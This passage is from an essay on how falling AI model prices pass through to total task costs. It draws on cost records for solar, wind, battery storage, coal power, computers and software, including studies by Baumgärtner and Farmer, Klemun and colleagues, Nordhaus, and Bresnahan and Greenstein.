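It is better to collect separate data on the components. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for wind power and estimated a cost floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which simpler learning curves miss. An organisation that uses AI can do the same by recording model costs, staff time and maintenance separately. Because model costs fall so fast, a constant overhead should become apparent within two or three years if the organisation keeps the task and the standard the same.

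### Which costs stay constant

Assumed cost floors have a poor record. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compiles the floors that energy modellers set for the cost of solar power systems between 1997 and 2020. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and modellers then adopted lower ones, with little explanation of where either the old or the new values came from. The paper also reports no obvious evidence, in a database of more than 100 technologies, that learning slows as technologies mature.

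They consider it more defensible to split a cost into a part that falls with experience and a part that does not, but only if there is evidence for the split. In one model they criticise, the cost of a solar installation's power conditioner is fixed, even though the conditioner closely resembles an inverter, which has become cheaper with experience. They accept a minimum cost for energy from crops, because landowners can grow food instead and will do so if energy crops pay too little.

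*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* divides the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into fuel, construction and operation. The price of coal fluctuated over that period without a lasting trend, but the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour fell for decades because plants became more efficient. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years. Once efficiency levelled off at 32–34%, the price of coal became the main influence on fuel cost. The paper concludes that the cost of coal power has a floor that fluctuates with the price of coal.

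Human review of AI output has a similar cost structure. Reviewing a claim costs the handler's hourly wage multiplied by the time spent on it. The wage depends largely on what other employers pay, and the insurer has little reason to expect it to fall. The time per claim, like the coal burned per kilowatt-hour, can fall a long way before it stops. A forecaster who assumes a cost floor because wages do not fall is also assuming that the time per claim does not fall, which needs separate evidence.

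### Redesigning the work around the cheap input

When the token price falls, an organisation can change how it does a task, rather than keeping tokens and staff time per task fixed as assumed so far. Suppose that, for the $100 task with $20 of model use and $80 of overhead, running the model five times and comparing the answers would cut overhead to $50. At the original token price this design would cost $150, $100 of it for the model, so the organisation would not choose it. After the token price falls tenfold, the new design costs $60 and the old one $82. The 90% fall in the token price has then lowered the total by 40%, an average of 0.44% for each 1%, which is more than twice the model's initial cost share of 0.20.

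For a small price change, the cost share is still the right measure. A 1% cut in the token price saves 20 cents with the old design, and the new design would cost $149, so the organisation has no reason to switch. Redesign raises pass-through only when the price changes enough to make a different way of working the cheapest.

Economists summarise how easily buyers can switch between inputs with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities used when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is constant, the total as a fraction of its starting level is

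[s r^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

where s is again the initial share and r the component's price relative to the start. (When σ is exactly 1, the expression becomes r^s.) With σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, and the formula reduces to the one for the simple sum. For a 20% share and a tenfold price fall, the $100 task costs $82 if σ is 0, $75 if it is 0.5, $63 if it is 1 and $36 if it is 2. The floor also depends on σ. If the component were free, the task would cost $80 with σ = 0 and $64 with σ = 0.5, while at 1 or above there is no floor at all.

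Which value suits AI is an open question, but there is historical evidence on automation in general. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of tasks with an elasticity below 1, so the remaining tasks, which they call weak links, limit output however cheap the others become. A firm automates a task when machines and workers cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than workers do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had improved just as much.

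By that estimate, a forecast that assumes work won't be redesigned leaves out most of the eventual benefit of a cheap input. However, the 87% figure is preliminary. It depends on a record of which tasks firms had automated, which Jones and Tonetti compiled by querying ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. The figure also doesn't measure how quickly a single organisation can redesign its work.

### Overhead that depends on the model

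The simple sum also assumes that a change in the model leaves other costs as they were. If each 1% fall in model cost brings with it a fall of e% in overhead, then

pass-through = s + (1 − s)e

With a 20% share and e = 0.1, pass-through is 0.28 instead of 0.20. The difference matters more as the model's share shrinks, because pass-through then approaches e instead of zero. At e = 0.1, overhead falls by about 21% each time the model becomes ten times cheaper, so the $100 task costs about $66 after one tenfold fall and $51 after two, and the cost can keep falling toward zero. People who disagree about whether overhead will persist largely disagree about the size of e.

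Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* that better solar hardware also lowered the cost of designing and installing systems. A forecaster who expects better models to cut overhead in the same way has to avoid counting the same progress twice. A fall in a model's quality-adjusted price does not by itself imply fewer mistakes, because an organisation can take progress as a lower price for the same quality, better quality for the same price, or some of each. If it keeps paying $20 for the model and the better quality cuts overhead from $80 to $50, the task costs $70, compared with $82 if it pays $2 for a model with the old error rate.

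The cheapest component therefore does not always give the lowest total. Ferioli and colleagues make the same point about storing carbon dioxide underground, where paying more to transport the gas to a safer site may save a larger sum on monitoring. Conversely, saving money on an AI model can raise other costs. If a cheaper, more brittle model cuts model cost from $20 to $2 but its extra mistakes raise overhead from $80 to $95, the total cost of the task falls only from $100 to $97.

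Connections between parts can also slow improvement. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) derives a learning curve whose exponent is 1/(d*γ), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component and d* is the design complexity. In the simplest designs, d* is the number of connections per component. If γ is 1, a d* of 3 gives a learning rate of 21%, and a d* of 10 gives 7%. The theory implies that engineers could speed up learning by reducing the connections. The insurer, for example, might put a standard interface between the model and the payment system so that it can replace the model without rebuilding the connection.

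An organisation cannot estimate e from a fall in overhead alone. If overhead falls by 15% a year because staff are getting used to the system, it may keep falling even when models stop improving, and a faster fall in model prices would not speed it up. To estimate e, the organisation would have to compare overhead before and after a change of model, with the same staff and procedure. Until then, it can test its conclusions against several learning structures, as Atouife and Jenkins recommend after finding that equally plausible structures gave widely different costs for electrolysers.

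## Evidence from solar, wind and batteries on the costs around the component

Solar, wind and battery projects have decades of cost records, which show how the costs around a component changed as the component got cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that collects project costs, estimates that total installed cost has fallen since 2010 by 87% for solar power, 55% for onshore wind and 93% for battery storage, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). The main component got cheaper in all three, but the totals fell by different amounts, partly because the surrounding costs did not change in the same way.

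Researchers group those surrounding costs in two ways. Balance-of-system cost is all investment cost other than the module or turbine. In solar power it includes mounting frames, cables, permits, labour and inverters, which convert the panels' direct current for the grid. Soft cost is the part of system cost that is not equipment, such as design, permits and installation labour, so it excludes inverters.

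### Solar and wind by the same method

Baumgärtner and Farmer gathered about 20,000 national figures on solar and onshore wind from statistical agencies, industry reports and academic papers. They split the cost of a unit of electricity, L, as follows:

L = (I × C + O) / Y

I is the investment per kilowatt of capacity, made up of the cost of the module or turbine plus the balance-of-system cost. C is the fraction of I that the owner pays back to investors each year, O is the yearly cost of operation and maintenance, and Y is the electricity that a kilowatt of capacity generates in a year. Because C multiplies I, halving the investment also halves the payments to investors, so financing sets no separate minimum cost.

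Few countries publish balance-of-system costs, so Baumgärtner and Farmer estimated them by subtracting the price of the module or turbine from total investment. For wind, they used turbine prices from about a year and a half earlier, since developers order turbines well before a wind farm opens. Any error in the component's price carries over into the balance-of-system estimate. For example, if a country pays more than the world price for modules, its balance-of-system costs appear higher than they are.

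In the paper's data, the costs of the solar module and its balance of system both fell by about 12% a year, a rate that halves a cost in five and a half years. The paper's summary dates the decline from 1990, but according to its main text, the balance-of-system data begin in 2000. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper a year from 1980, while wind's balance-of-system cost fluctuated for almost three decades with no overall decline.

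Baumgärtner and Farmer also related these costs to worldwide deployment. Their estimate for solar implies that balance-of-system cost fell about 22% with each doubling of capacity, close to the learning rate of the modules, and deployment accounted for 79% of the variation within countries. For wind, the implied rate was below 2%, indistinguishable from zero, and deployment accounted for less than 1% of the variation. They repeated the wind calculation with turbine orders placed from zero to three years ahead, and no version showed a decline significant at the 5% level.

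National solar costs moved so closely together that the records of 42 countries contain only about as much independent information as five unrelated series would. The wind series are more independent, equivalent to about 17 unrelated series.

If these trends continue, wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, compared with about $8 for solar. Since wind's floor is about $35, even free turbines could then save only another $8. In simulations by Baumgärtner and Farmer, projecting the two parts separately gave smaller errors than projecting the total when one part fell and the other did not, even with few years of data. Projecting the total worked about as well when both parts fell at the same rate, as in solar.

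The level of the wind floor is less certain than its existence. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs 2025* reports an average cost of $33 per megawatt-hour for electricity from new onshore wind farms in 2025, already below the $35 floor. The two figures are not directly comparable, because IRENA's is a weighted average for a year in which China built about three quarters of the new wind capacity, whereas Baumgärtner and Farmer gave each country equal weight when they averaged balance-of-system costs. They also used the electricity that wind farms actually generated, which is often less than developers had predicted. The $35 is therefore probably better read as a floor for a typical country than for the cheapest one.

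Solar costs do not fall every year either. IRENA's figure for solar electricity stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, and the research company BloombergNEF estimated that the cost of a typical solar farm with fixed panels rose 6%, as TaiyangNews' *Battery Storage Project Costs In 2025 Dropped To Record Lows Since 2009* reports.

### Why solar's soft costs fell

Klemun and colleagues found that most of the fall in solar's balance-of-system cost came from changes in hardware rather than from more efficient installers and permit offices. They separated costs from the features of the technology that determine them. Installation labour, for instance, is a soft cost, but it depends both on how the crew works, which they call soft technology, and on how much power each panel produces, which is a hardware feature.

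A simple version of the installation cost makes the distinction clear:

labour cost per watt = (hours per panel × hourly wage) / watts per panel

Suppose a crew needs one hour of labour per panel at $30 an hour. With 200-watt panels, labour costs 15 cents per watt. If engineers double the panel's efficiency without making it larger, labour costs 7.5 cents per watt, although the crew works as before. An analyst who only added up cost categories would see soft cost halve and might credit better installation practices.

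Klemun and colleagues applied a model of this kind to entire solar energy systems. The cost of installing one has fallen by more than 99% since 1980, and they attribute only 10 to 15% of that decline to soft technology, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*. Soft technology includes permitting rules, supply chain management and system design methods. Earlier estimates had attributed a larger share of the decline to it.

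Their clearest example is module efficiency, which doubled between 1980 and 2017 and by itself lowered system cost by 17%. About 40% of that saving, or nearly 7 of the 17 percentage points, came through soft costs, as design and installation became cheaper without being reorganised. This happened because more efficient modules need less space for the same power, and many other costs depend on the number and area of panels. A faster permit process, by contrast, reduces few costs other than that of permits.

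Soft costs nevertheless became a larger share of the total cost, typically 35 to 64%, because they fell more slowly than hardware costs. Klemun and colleagues suggest two ways to lower them further. Engineers can design simpler, more standardised equipment that needs less work on site, or installers and governments can improve the work itself, for example with automated permitting.

### Reconciling the two studies

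Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the costs around the module fell as fast as the cost of the module itself, while Klemun and colleagues find that soft costs lagged behind hardware costs. The findings differ partly because the two studies define these costs differently. Baumgärtner and Farmer's balance-of-system cost includes inverters and mounting frames, which are made in factories and traded internationally. If this equipment became cheaper faster than labour and permits did, balance-of-system cost could have fallen as fast as module cost even while soft cost lagged. The studies also cover different periods, and the balance-of-system series begins two decades later than Klemun and colleagues' analysis.

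Small differences in the rate of decline also compound, so the surrounding costs can make up most of the total even when the two trends look almost parallel on a chart. Baumgärtner and Farmer describe the two solar trends as similar, not identical, and give 2023 costs of $260 per kilowatt for the module and $300 to $900 for the balance of system. If the two costs had been equal in 2000, and the module had then fallen 12% a year and the balance of system 10%, the balance of system would have made up 63% of the investment by 2023.

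Another difference is that Baumgärtner and Farmer measured how fast the surrounding costs fell, while Klemun and colleagues investigated why they fell. Installation costs can fall rapidly with little change in how installers work if the panels improve.

Module and installation costs both fell by 12% a year, but this doesn't show that a cheaper module makes installation cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer found no significant correlation between the yearly changes in the two costs. The series are short, so the test could easily miss a real connection. But the result is also what one would expect if installation cost depends on the module's efficiency and not on its price. When a manufacturer accepts a thinner profit margin, the module costs less but takes just as long to install. The parameter e from the arithmetic of cost shares, the percentage fall in overhead that accompanies a 1% fall in component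 cost, therefore depends on why the component got cheaper.

### Batteries, from the cell to the finished project

A grid battery is built in several stages, each with its own price. Manufacturers make cells, assemble them into packs, and install the packs in container-sized enclosures with power electronics and control software. Builders then prepare the site, install the containers and connect them to the grid.

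In late 2025, Ember, an energy research organisation, used interviews and auction results to estimate the cost of large battery projects outside China and the United States. Cells sold for about $40 per kilowatt-hour of storage in China, the complete equipment cost about $75 delivered, and the finished project cost about $125. Cells made up roughly 32% of the total, so halving their price would cut the project's cost by about 16%, and free cells would leave it at about $85. Installation and grid connection accounted for $50. This ranged from $30 to $100, mainly because of the price of the grid connection, which is close to zero for a battery at an existing solar plant.

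Price surveys show how much of a fall in battery pack prices reaches the buyer of a complete storage system. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports that the average pack for stationary storage cost $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 45% less than in 2024. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025), citing a separate BloombergNEF survey, reports that the average price of a complete system fell 31% to $117 per kilowatt-hour. These declines imply 2024 prices of about $127 for packs and $170 for complete systems.

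In dollars, the pack became $57 cheaper and the system $53 cheaper, so buyers received nearly all of the saving. The cost of the rest of the system went from about $42 to $47, but this small rise may not be real, because both figures come from subtracting one survey from another. The pass-through was 31/45, or 0.69, close to the 0.75 expected from the pack's initial share of the system cost if other costs had stayed constant. BloombergNEF's benchmark cost per megawatt-hour for a whole four-hour project (one that can deliver full power for four hours) fell by 27%, a pass-through of 0.60.

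Engineers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory expect a similar pattern in the next decade. *Cost Projections for Utility-Scale Battery Storage* (Cole, Ramasamy and Turan, 2025) adds up the costs of the parts of an American four-hour system. The total was $334 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, including $210 for battery cabinets. The paper projects a total of $254 in 2035, including $128 for cabinets. The cabinets would become 39% cheaper, while all other costs would stay near $125. The two years are not fully comparable, because the 2024 figures are market prices and the 2035 figures are the lowest prices at which suppliers could stay in business. The laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), also expects packs to contribute more of the future savings than installation and other surrounding costs (NLR, *Utility-Scale Battery Storage*).

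A few of the surrounding costs in this estimate change automatically with the price of the hardware. Sales tax is a percentage of the equipment's price, and the developer's profit is a fixed markup on it. Together they fall from $31 to $23 by 2035 without anyone working more efficiently. Permitting and on-site labour hardly change, but they come to only about $5 per kilowatt-hour. Soft costs make up about 15% of the 2024 total, a far smaller share than in solar power.

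Over a longer period the surrounding costs did fall. Average pack prices fell 93% after inflation from 2010 to 2025, according to BloombergNEF. Energy-Storage.news' *IRENA*, an article on round-the-clock renewable power, reports IRENA's estimate that the cost of complete installations also fell 93%, from $2,634 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $197 in 2024. If the cost of packs, which is part of the total, fell by about the same percentage as the total, the remaining costs must have fallen by about that much too.

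| Component and system | Period | Fall in component | Fall in system | Average pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage packs and complete equipment | 2024 to 2025 | 45% | 31% | 0.69 |
| Storage packs and whole four-hour projects | 2024 to 2025 | 45% | 27% | 0.60 |
| Battery cabinets and installed American systems (projection) | 2024 to 2035 | 39% | 24% | 0.61 |
| Packs for all uses and installed systems | 2010 to 2025 (packs), 2010 to 2024 (systems) | 93% | 93% | 1.0 |

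The long comparison is the least exact, because the pack series includes vehicle batteries and the kind of system people build may have changed. Longer-duration systems cost much less per kilowatt-hour, since a project needs the same inverter and much of the same grid equipment whether it stores one hour's output or four. Under the formula Cole and colleagues fitted for 2024, a one-hour system costs about $613 per kilowatt-hour and a four-hour system $334. A shift from one-hour to four-hour projects would cut the average by 46% even if no part became cheaper. Only a much larger change in the mix could explain a 93% fall, so the surrounding costs probably declined a good deal over those 14 years, even though they hardly moved in 2025.

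Pass-through also applies when prices rise. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, reports that the price of storage packs rose 23% to $89 in 2026 as demand for storage surged. If the rest of the system had stayed at its 2025 cost, the cost of the whole system would have risen only about 14%. Average pack prices were still 92% below their 2010 level, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

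### Differences between countries

Buyers in different countries can pay very different totals for systems that use nearly the same component. Solar soft costs in Germany are about half of those in the United States, MIT News reports, although both countries can buy modules on the world market. Jessika Trancik, the senior researcher on the study, suggests that regulation, culture and the way firms deal with one another may explain such gaps. Some causes, such as lower wages, reduce soft costs without making the work more efficient, and few people would recommend cutting wages to make solar power cheaper.

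Investment cost also explains only part of why solar and wind electricity costs more in some countries than in others. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, half of the variation between countries in solar cost comes from how much electricity a panel generates, which depends mostly on sunshine. Investment cost and the cost of capital contribute about a quarter each. For wind, the cost of capital contributes the most, about 40%. A turbine that is a good investment in a country with low interest rates can therefore be a poor one at the same price where rates are higher.

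The two solar studies disagree about how long national differences last. Klemun and colleagues found that countries with good deployment practices 20 years ago still have better ones today, while those with poor practices improved little. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that when a country's balance-of-system cost is above the world average, about two thirds of the gap disappears in five to seven years. They suspect that countries learn from one another. In their tests, a model in which solar costs everywhere follow worldwide deployment gave more accurate ranges than one in which each country learns only from its own projects.

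Definitions also explain some of this disagreement, since prices of traded equipment should converge more readily than permit rules. Baumgärtner and Farmer's model contributes too, because it gives every country the same long-run average and so cannot forecast that a country will stay expensive permanently. IRENA expects some gaps to last. According to Argus Media, it thinks costs could stay higher in Europe and North America because of permit delays and higher balance-of-system costs.

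The relative cost gap between Chinese and American battery storage systems has widened. In 2025, BloombergNEF found that the average battery pack cost 44% more in North America than in China. The gap is much larger for complete storage systems. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, cites a BloombergNEF analyst's estimate that Chinese systems cost about half as much as American ones in 2023 and about a third as much in 2025. Tariffs probably account for part of the change. But the ratio would have grown even without tariffs if pack prices fell everywhere and the extra American costs stayed the same. For example, if a system costs $100 in one country and $200 in another, a cheaper component that saves $50 in each lowers the costs to $50 and $150, and the ratio rises from two to three.

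### What predicts falling surrounding costs

Standard installation seems to be the most important difference between solar and wind. Solar panels stayed about the same size as they improved, so builders could repeat the same work and gain experience. Wind turbines became cheaper per kilowatt largely because manufacturers made them bigger and taller, which also made them harder to install. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that this difficulty cancelled out whatever builders learned. They call the explanation plausible but did not test it directly. If it is right, progress in a component can raise the costs around it, in which case e is negative and pass-through is lower than the cost share.

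Surrounding costs also fall when they depend on a feature of the hardware that is improving, such as the efficiency of solar modules or the energy density of batteries (the amount of energy that fits in a given space). An executive at the Chinese manufacturer Envision told 陆 that larger cells reduce a project's land, cabling and construction costs, because the same storage capacity needs fewer containers. Envision sells such batteries, so its account is not neutral, but Klemun and colleagues measured the same mechanism in solar power. Fire requirements can limit the benefit. They differ between Chinese provinces, and where they require wide gaps between containers, a project may lose some of the land savings.

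It also helps if an improvement made in one place can be used elsewhere. A manufacturer can sell a better inverter everywhere, but a simpler permit form lowers costs only in the town that adopts it. Klemun and colleagues found that countries readily shared the benefits of better hardware but seldom adopted one another's deployment practices. A practice can spread further if a company builds it into a product. For example, when a manufacturer ships a battery container with its cooling, fire suppression and control system already in place, local contractors don't have to install them on site.

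Three technologies are too few to establish a general rule, and researchers proposed these explanations after they knew how the costs had moved. The explanations are therefore more useful as questions to ask about each overhead cost than as a formula. Klemun and colleagues recommend mapping which costs depend on which features before collecting any data on rates of change. For the insurer that uses AI to settle claims, the map would show that staff time for corrections depends on the model's error rate, integration work depends on the age and design of the insurer's own software, and compliance costs depend partly on local law. A better model is a reason to expect savings only in the costs that depend on the model, and finding out whether better models also reduce integration work would require evidence from AI deployments.

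### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Solar's surrounding costs kept up with a component that became 12% cheaper each year. Quality-adjusted AI prices have fallen by 40% a year or more, and no surrounding cost in the energy record fell nearly that fast over a long period.

A solar farm's surrounding costs also come mostly at the start. Baumgärtner and Farmer put yearly operation and maintenance at about 1% of the investment for solar and 3% for wind. Much of an AI system's overhead, by contrast, continues for as long as the system runs. A settled claim can also be wrong, and the cost of checking it may depend on how serious a mistake would be. Energy data contain no good equivalent of that cost, because kilowatt-hours are interchangeable and no one inspects each one.

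Other differences make a faster decline more likely for AI. An AI model can do some of the surrounding work itself, whereas a more efficient solar panel reduces installation time but still leaves people to apply for the permit and design the mounting frame. Software is also much cheaper to copy than a construction crew's skill. If a supplier builds a connector for a common claims system, thousands of insurers can use it at little extra cost. An insurer with its own unusual system benefits less, much as a solar developer benefits little from a simpler permit form in another country.

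Forecasters can therefore use the energy record for cautious starting assumptions, but not as an upper limit on how fast AI overhead might fall. If the $80 of overhead in the earlier example behaves like wind's balance-of-system cost, it will still be $80 in ten years. If it falls at the solar rate of 12% a year, it will be about $42 after five years and $22 after ten. A forecaster who assumes a much faster decline needs to identify the specific work that AI will take over or make unnecessary.

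## Evidence from chips, computers and business software

Business computing is a closer precedent for AI than solar power is, because firms had to fit the cheap component into their own procedures before they got much use from it. Statisticians have tracked the prices of chips and computers for decades, but records of what a working business system costs are much poorer.

### From the chip to the computer

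Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and calculated the cost of a standard amount of computation on each, including running costs. Adjusted for inflation, that cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850, when clerks calculated by hand, and 2006. Progress in transistors carried over fully into computing speed, and between 1982 and 2001 computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied, because a computer's speed depends on more than transistor density.

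Computer prices reflected only part of the progress in chips. Nordhaus compares indices from two American statistical agencies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), with academic estimates by Berndt and Rappaport and by Chwelos. All adjust for quality and inflation. The paper gives logarithmic rates, which look larger than ordinary percentages, so the table converts them.

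| What the series prices | Compiled by | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Nordhaus | 1990 to 2002 | 44% |
| Semiconductors | BLS | 1990 to 2004 | 40% |
| Personal computers | Berndt and Rappaport | 1989 to 1999 | 32% |
| Desktop computers | Chwelos | 1990 to 1998 | 31% |
| Personal computers and workstations | BLS | 1993 to 2004 | 27% |
| Personal computers | BEA | 1990 to 2004 | 25% |
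| Computers and peripherals | BEA | 1990 to 2004 | 16% |

At the rates in the official indices, semiconductors became about 1,200 times cheaper between 1990 and 2004, personal computers 55 times cheaper, and the broad group of computers and peripherals 12 times cheaper.

The processor's share of a computer's price explains part of the gap. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The processor was therefore 27% of the price, and the computer would still have cost $591 if the processor had been free. If that share had stayed constant and no other prices had changed, a 40% fall in chip prices would have made the computer about 11% cheaper. Personal computer prices fell 25% a year, so the prices of the other parts must have fallen too, by about 19% a year. This estimate is rough because the other parts include memory chips and the shares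 shifted over time, but it suggests that prices for the hardware around the processor fell about half as fast as chip prices.

Nordhaus's index falls fastest because it measures only the cost of calculation. The official indices are based on the prices of a computer's components, including disk drives and other parts that have little to do with calculation. Other economists, including Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) in *The Productivity J-Curve*, have studied the changes firms make around computers. Nordhaus leaves out those changes and the cost of software.

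Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. They took account of new types of chip and of cloud computing, in which firms rent computers over the internet.

### Boehm's forecast

Engineers noticed early that software was not getting cheaper as fast as hardware. In *Computer Software*, Armerding (1968) wrote that the cost of developing and maintaining programs was approaching the cost of the hardware and had perhaps passed it. In May 1973 Barry Boehm, another researcher at the RAND Corporation, published a chart in which software's share of the cost of computer systems rose steeply from 1955 and reached 90% by 1985. The last part of the curve was a forecast, but many later writers quoted it as fact.

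The forecast rested on a few large government projects. The blog article *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (Shape of Code, 2023) traces the chart to an Air Force study of command and control systems and finds three examples in a RAND report that Boehm wrote in 1972. The Air Force expected to spend three times as much on software as on hardware, which put software at 75% of the combined cost. Software made up about 90% of the cost of one military system, which had $722 million of software and $50–100 million of hardware. NASA had recently spent $200 million on software and $100 million on hardware, a software share of 67%. An earlier article on the same blog, *Cost ratio for bespoke hardware+software* (2019), points out that these were custom systems, not commercial products.

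In 1982 the engineer Harvey Cragon compared the forecast with what had happened and found that, in several large parts of the computer market, the split between hardware and software was about the same as Boehm had reported for the early 1970s. Boehm replied that Cragon had misread some points but that they agreed on the major ones. In 1983 Werner Frank, who had made a similar prediction in 1968, called the forecast "Myth No. 1" and accepted part of the blame for it.

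Hardware prices fell more than enough for the forecast to come true. A curve that Shape of Code fitted to Boehm's chart puts software at about 78% of cost in 1973. Nordhaus's estimates imply that computing power became about 94% cheaper between 1973 and 1985. If buyers had bought the same amount of computing and spent the same on software, hardware's share would have dropped from 22% to less than 2%. But they bought more hardware because it was cheaper, and they could use one program on many machines.

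Suppose a system needs $9 million of software and $1 million of hardware. If one organisation builds it for itself, software makes up 90% of the cost. If 50 organisations install the same program, each with its own $1 million of hardware, the total is $59 million, of which software makes up 15%. The cost per organisation falls from $10 million to $1.18 million, even though programmer productivity and hardware prices haven't changed. Cragon gave essentially this explanation, saying that software dominates the budget of one-of-a-kind systems but that its share can shrink dramatically when many sites use it.

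Boehm's projection may have been close for custom systems. A trend that Shape of Code fitted to figures from a 1984 report puts software at 84% of the US Defense Department's computing budget by 1990, though this is also a projection. None of these figures measures how much work was completed, so a forecaster cannot use them to tell whether software cost per unit of work rose or fell.

### Co-invention and the move away from mainframes

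Even when software is available, a firm has to decide what to use it for and change its procedures. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, call this work co-invention. It includes writing or adapting programs and changing who does which job, what information each person receives and how managers supervise the work. For an insurer that adopts AI, it would include deciding which claims an AI agent may settle alone.

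They studied the move from mainframes, large central computers that ran payrolls and bank accounts, to client/server systems, in which personal computers use shared machines over a network. By the late 1980s technologists expected the new systems to combine the power of a mainframe with the ease of use of a personal computer, and forecast a fairly quick change. Hardware prices were a small part of the decision to switch. Hardware had historically made up between a fifth and a quarter of a central computing department's budget, so halving its price would have saved only 10% to 12.5% of that budget.

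Bresnahan and Greenstein used a market research company's annual survey of large computer users. From 1989 to 1994, they followed 12,545 sites that had a mainframe at the start, close to 60% of all such users in the United States. By 1994, 7,515 sites, or 60%, had bought some hardware that could act as a server, a third of them in the first year. But only 1,857 sites, or 15%, had removed their last mainframe. Both shares are probably a little low, because 2,549 sites left the survey before the end. Most of the growth in server capacity came from sites that already had servers, and total mainframe capacity was still rising.

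The order in which sites moved helps to explain the delay. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that the sites with the most complicated systems moved last, even though they had the most trouble with mainframes and so stood to gain the most. This suggests that the cost of adaptation affected the timing more than the potential gain did. The early movers were mostly scientific and engineering sites, in industries such as oil and gas, chemicals and electrical equipment, where a few specialists used computers mainly for calculation. Banks, insurers, and state and local governments, which made up about 45% of the sites, were late both to start and to finish.

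Custom software delayed the start of the move to servers, but only where it was part of a complex system. At sites with complex databases and many connected users, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of software written in-house (about 25 percentage points) lengthened the expected wait before the first server by 10–15%. At simple sites the same increase changed the wait by less than 3%. In-house software did not delay the removal of the last mainframe. Bresnahan and Greenstein therefore concluded that computing departments had needed time to work out how to rewrite their programs and went ahead once they knew how, rather than obstructing the change to protect their jobs.

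In comments published with the paper, the economists David Brownstone and Kenneth Flamm both pointed out that it contains no prices, so falling hardware and software prices could explain some of the changes over time. Flamm added that Bresnahan and Greenstein had no direct measure of complexity or adaptation costs and inferred both from the kinds of software each site used. Brownstone noted that a firm which expects better tools next year has a good reason to wait. These objections weaken any attempt to calculate adaptation costs from the delays. They matter less for the finding about which sites moved first, because all the sites faced much the same computer prices.

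The evidence is less clear on whether adaptation itself became cheaper. Programming tools improved, more programmers learned the new systems and the interfaces between machines became more stable. Bresnahan and Greenstein looked at how long sites kept old and new systems running together as insurance against failure, and their statistical model suggests that these overlaps became shorter. Their raw counts suggest the opposite. New capacity arrived a year before the site cut its old capacity in 84 of 367 switches in 1988–90 and in 165 of 332 in 1992–94.

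They attribute the slow pace of co-invention to a lack of reuse, since a new way of organising one insurer's claims department may not suit any other insurer. In this case the firms with the most to gain also moved last, so other firms could not learn from the most valuable projects.

### What firms invested around their computers

Several economists have tried to put a value on these organisational changes. Accounts rarely record them as assets, so Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, turned to the stock market. In simplified form, their method fits the equation

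market value = a × (ordinary assets) + b × (computer capital)

to data on many firms. If computers were worth what they cost and nothing else came with them, b would be about 1. The estimate was about 12, so a firm with an extra dollar of computer capital tended to be worth about $12 more. Hitt and colleagues do not take this to mean that a computer is worth twelve times its price. They attribute most of the other $11 to things that firms build around computers, such as new procedures and staff skills.

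If those $11 were all costs, computers would make up only a twelfth of the total investment, and a 90% fall in their price would reduce the total by 7.5%. But market value measures what investors expect an asset to earn, which can differ greatly from what it cost. In *Remarks* (Hall, Lev and colleagues, 2005), from a 2002 conference, the economist Robert Hall accepted that firms had built valuable intangible assets but argued that some of the value might be capital gains. Dell's way of making and selling computers, for instance, may have been worth far more than Dell spent developing it. Hall doubted that firms had made enough unrecorded investment in the 1990s to account for share prices.

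The same reasoning gives strange results for other years. Hall pointed out that around 1980 the stock and bond markets valued American companies at about half of what they had invested, which would make their intangible assets negative. Baruch Lev, an accounting researcher, cited the energy company Enron, which the market valued at $70 billion in 2000. Enron's reports for its last three years showed about $8 billion of physical assets, $700–800 million of trading software and no significant research spending. Treating the gap between its market value and its recorded assets as intangible investment would have meant counting hype and fraud as well.

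Another difficulty is that successful firms may buy more computers because they have more money. The figure of 12 therefore supports the view that organisational change was large compared with computer spending, but it is a poor estimate of the cost of that change and does not show whether the cost fell.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the same idea to explain why productivity statistics can be misleading after a major invention. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units, and moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures. Recorded output falls to 90 units, so productivity appears to fall by 10%, although the ten workers are building something useful. When the new procedures later allow 100 workers to produce 120 units, the statistics count the whole gain as productivity growth, although part of it is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. Measured productivity growth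 is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a chart of the error resembles the letter J.

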